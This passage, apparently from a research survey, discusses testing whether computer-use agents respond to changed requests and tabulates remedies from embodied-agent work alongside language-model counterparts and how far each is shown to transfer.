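Higher task success does not show that an agent responds correctly to a changed request. To check this, a tester can use Cartender's test of paired requests, resetting the software to the same page before each request. A second test would keep the request the same and change the page.

| Remedy for embodied agents | Counterpart for language models | Evidence of transfer |
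|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual labels and several instructions per scene | New tasks for explored pages and apps | Tested: task success rose, but this does not isolate instruction sensitivity |
| Contrastive loss | Contrastive instruction tuning | Tested: answers became more robust to rewording; changed requests remain a separate question |
| Hard negatives | Preference pairs that change one input | Tested with images; for instructions, suggested by analogy |
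| Instruction reconstruction | Instruction backtranslation | Tested: selected pairs helped, and unselected pairs failed to |
| Step-level labels | Short instructions for each action | Part of OS-Genesis, whose overall gains do not isolate their effect |
| Amplifying the instruction's effect, as in CAG | Comparing the model's actions with and without the request | Suggested by analogy, with a risk of ignoring warnings on the screen |
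| Masking, task scrubbing and causal adjustment | Hiding or discounting irrelevant page content | Suggested by analogy; the developer must first know which content is irrelevant |
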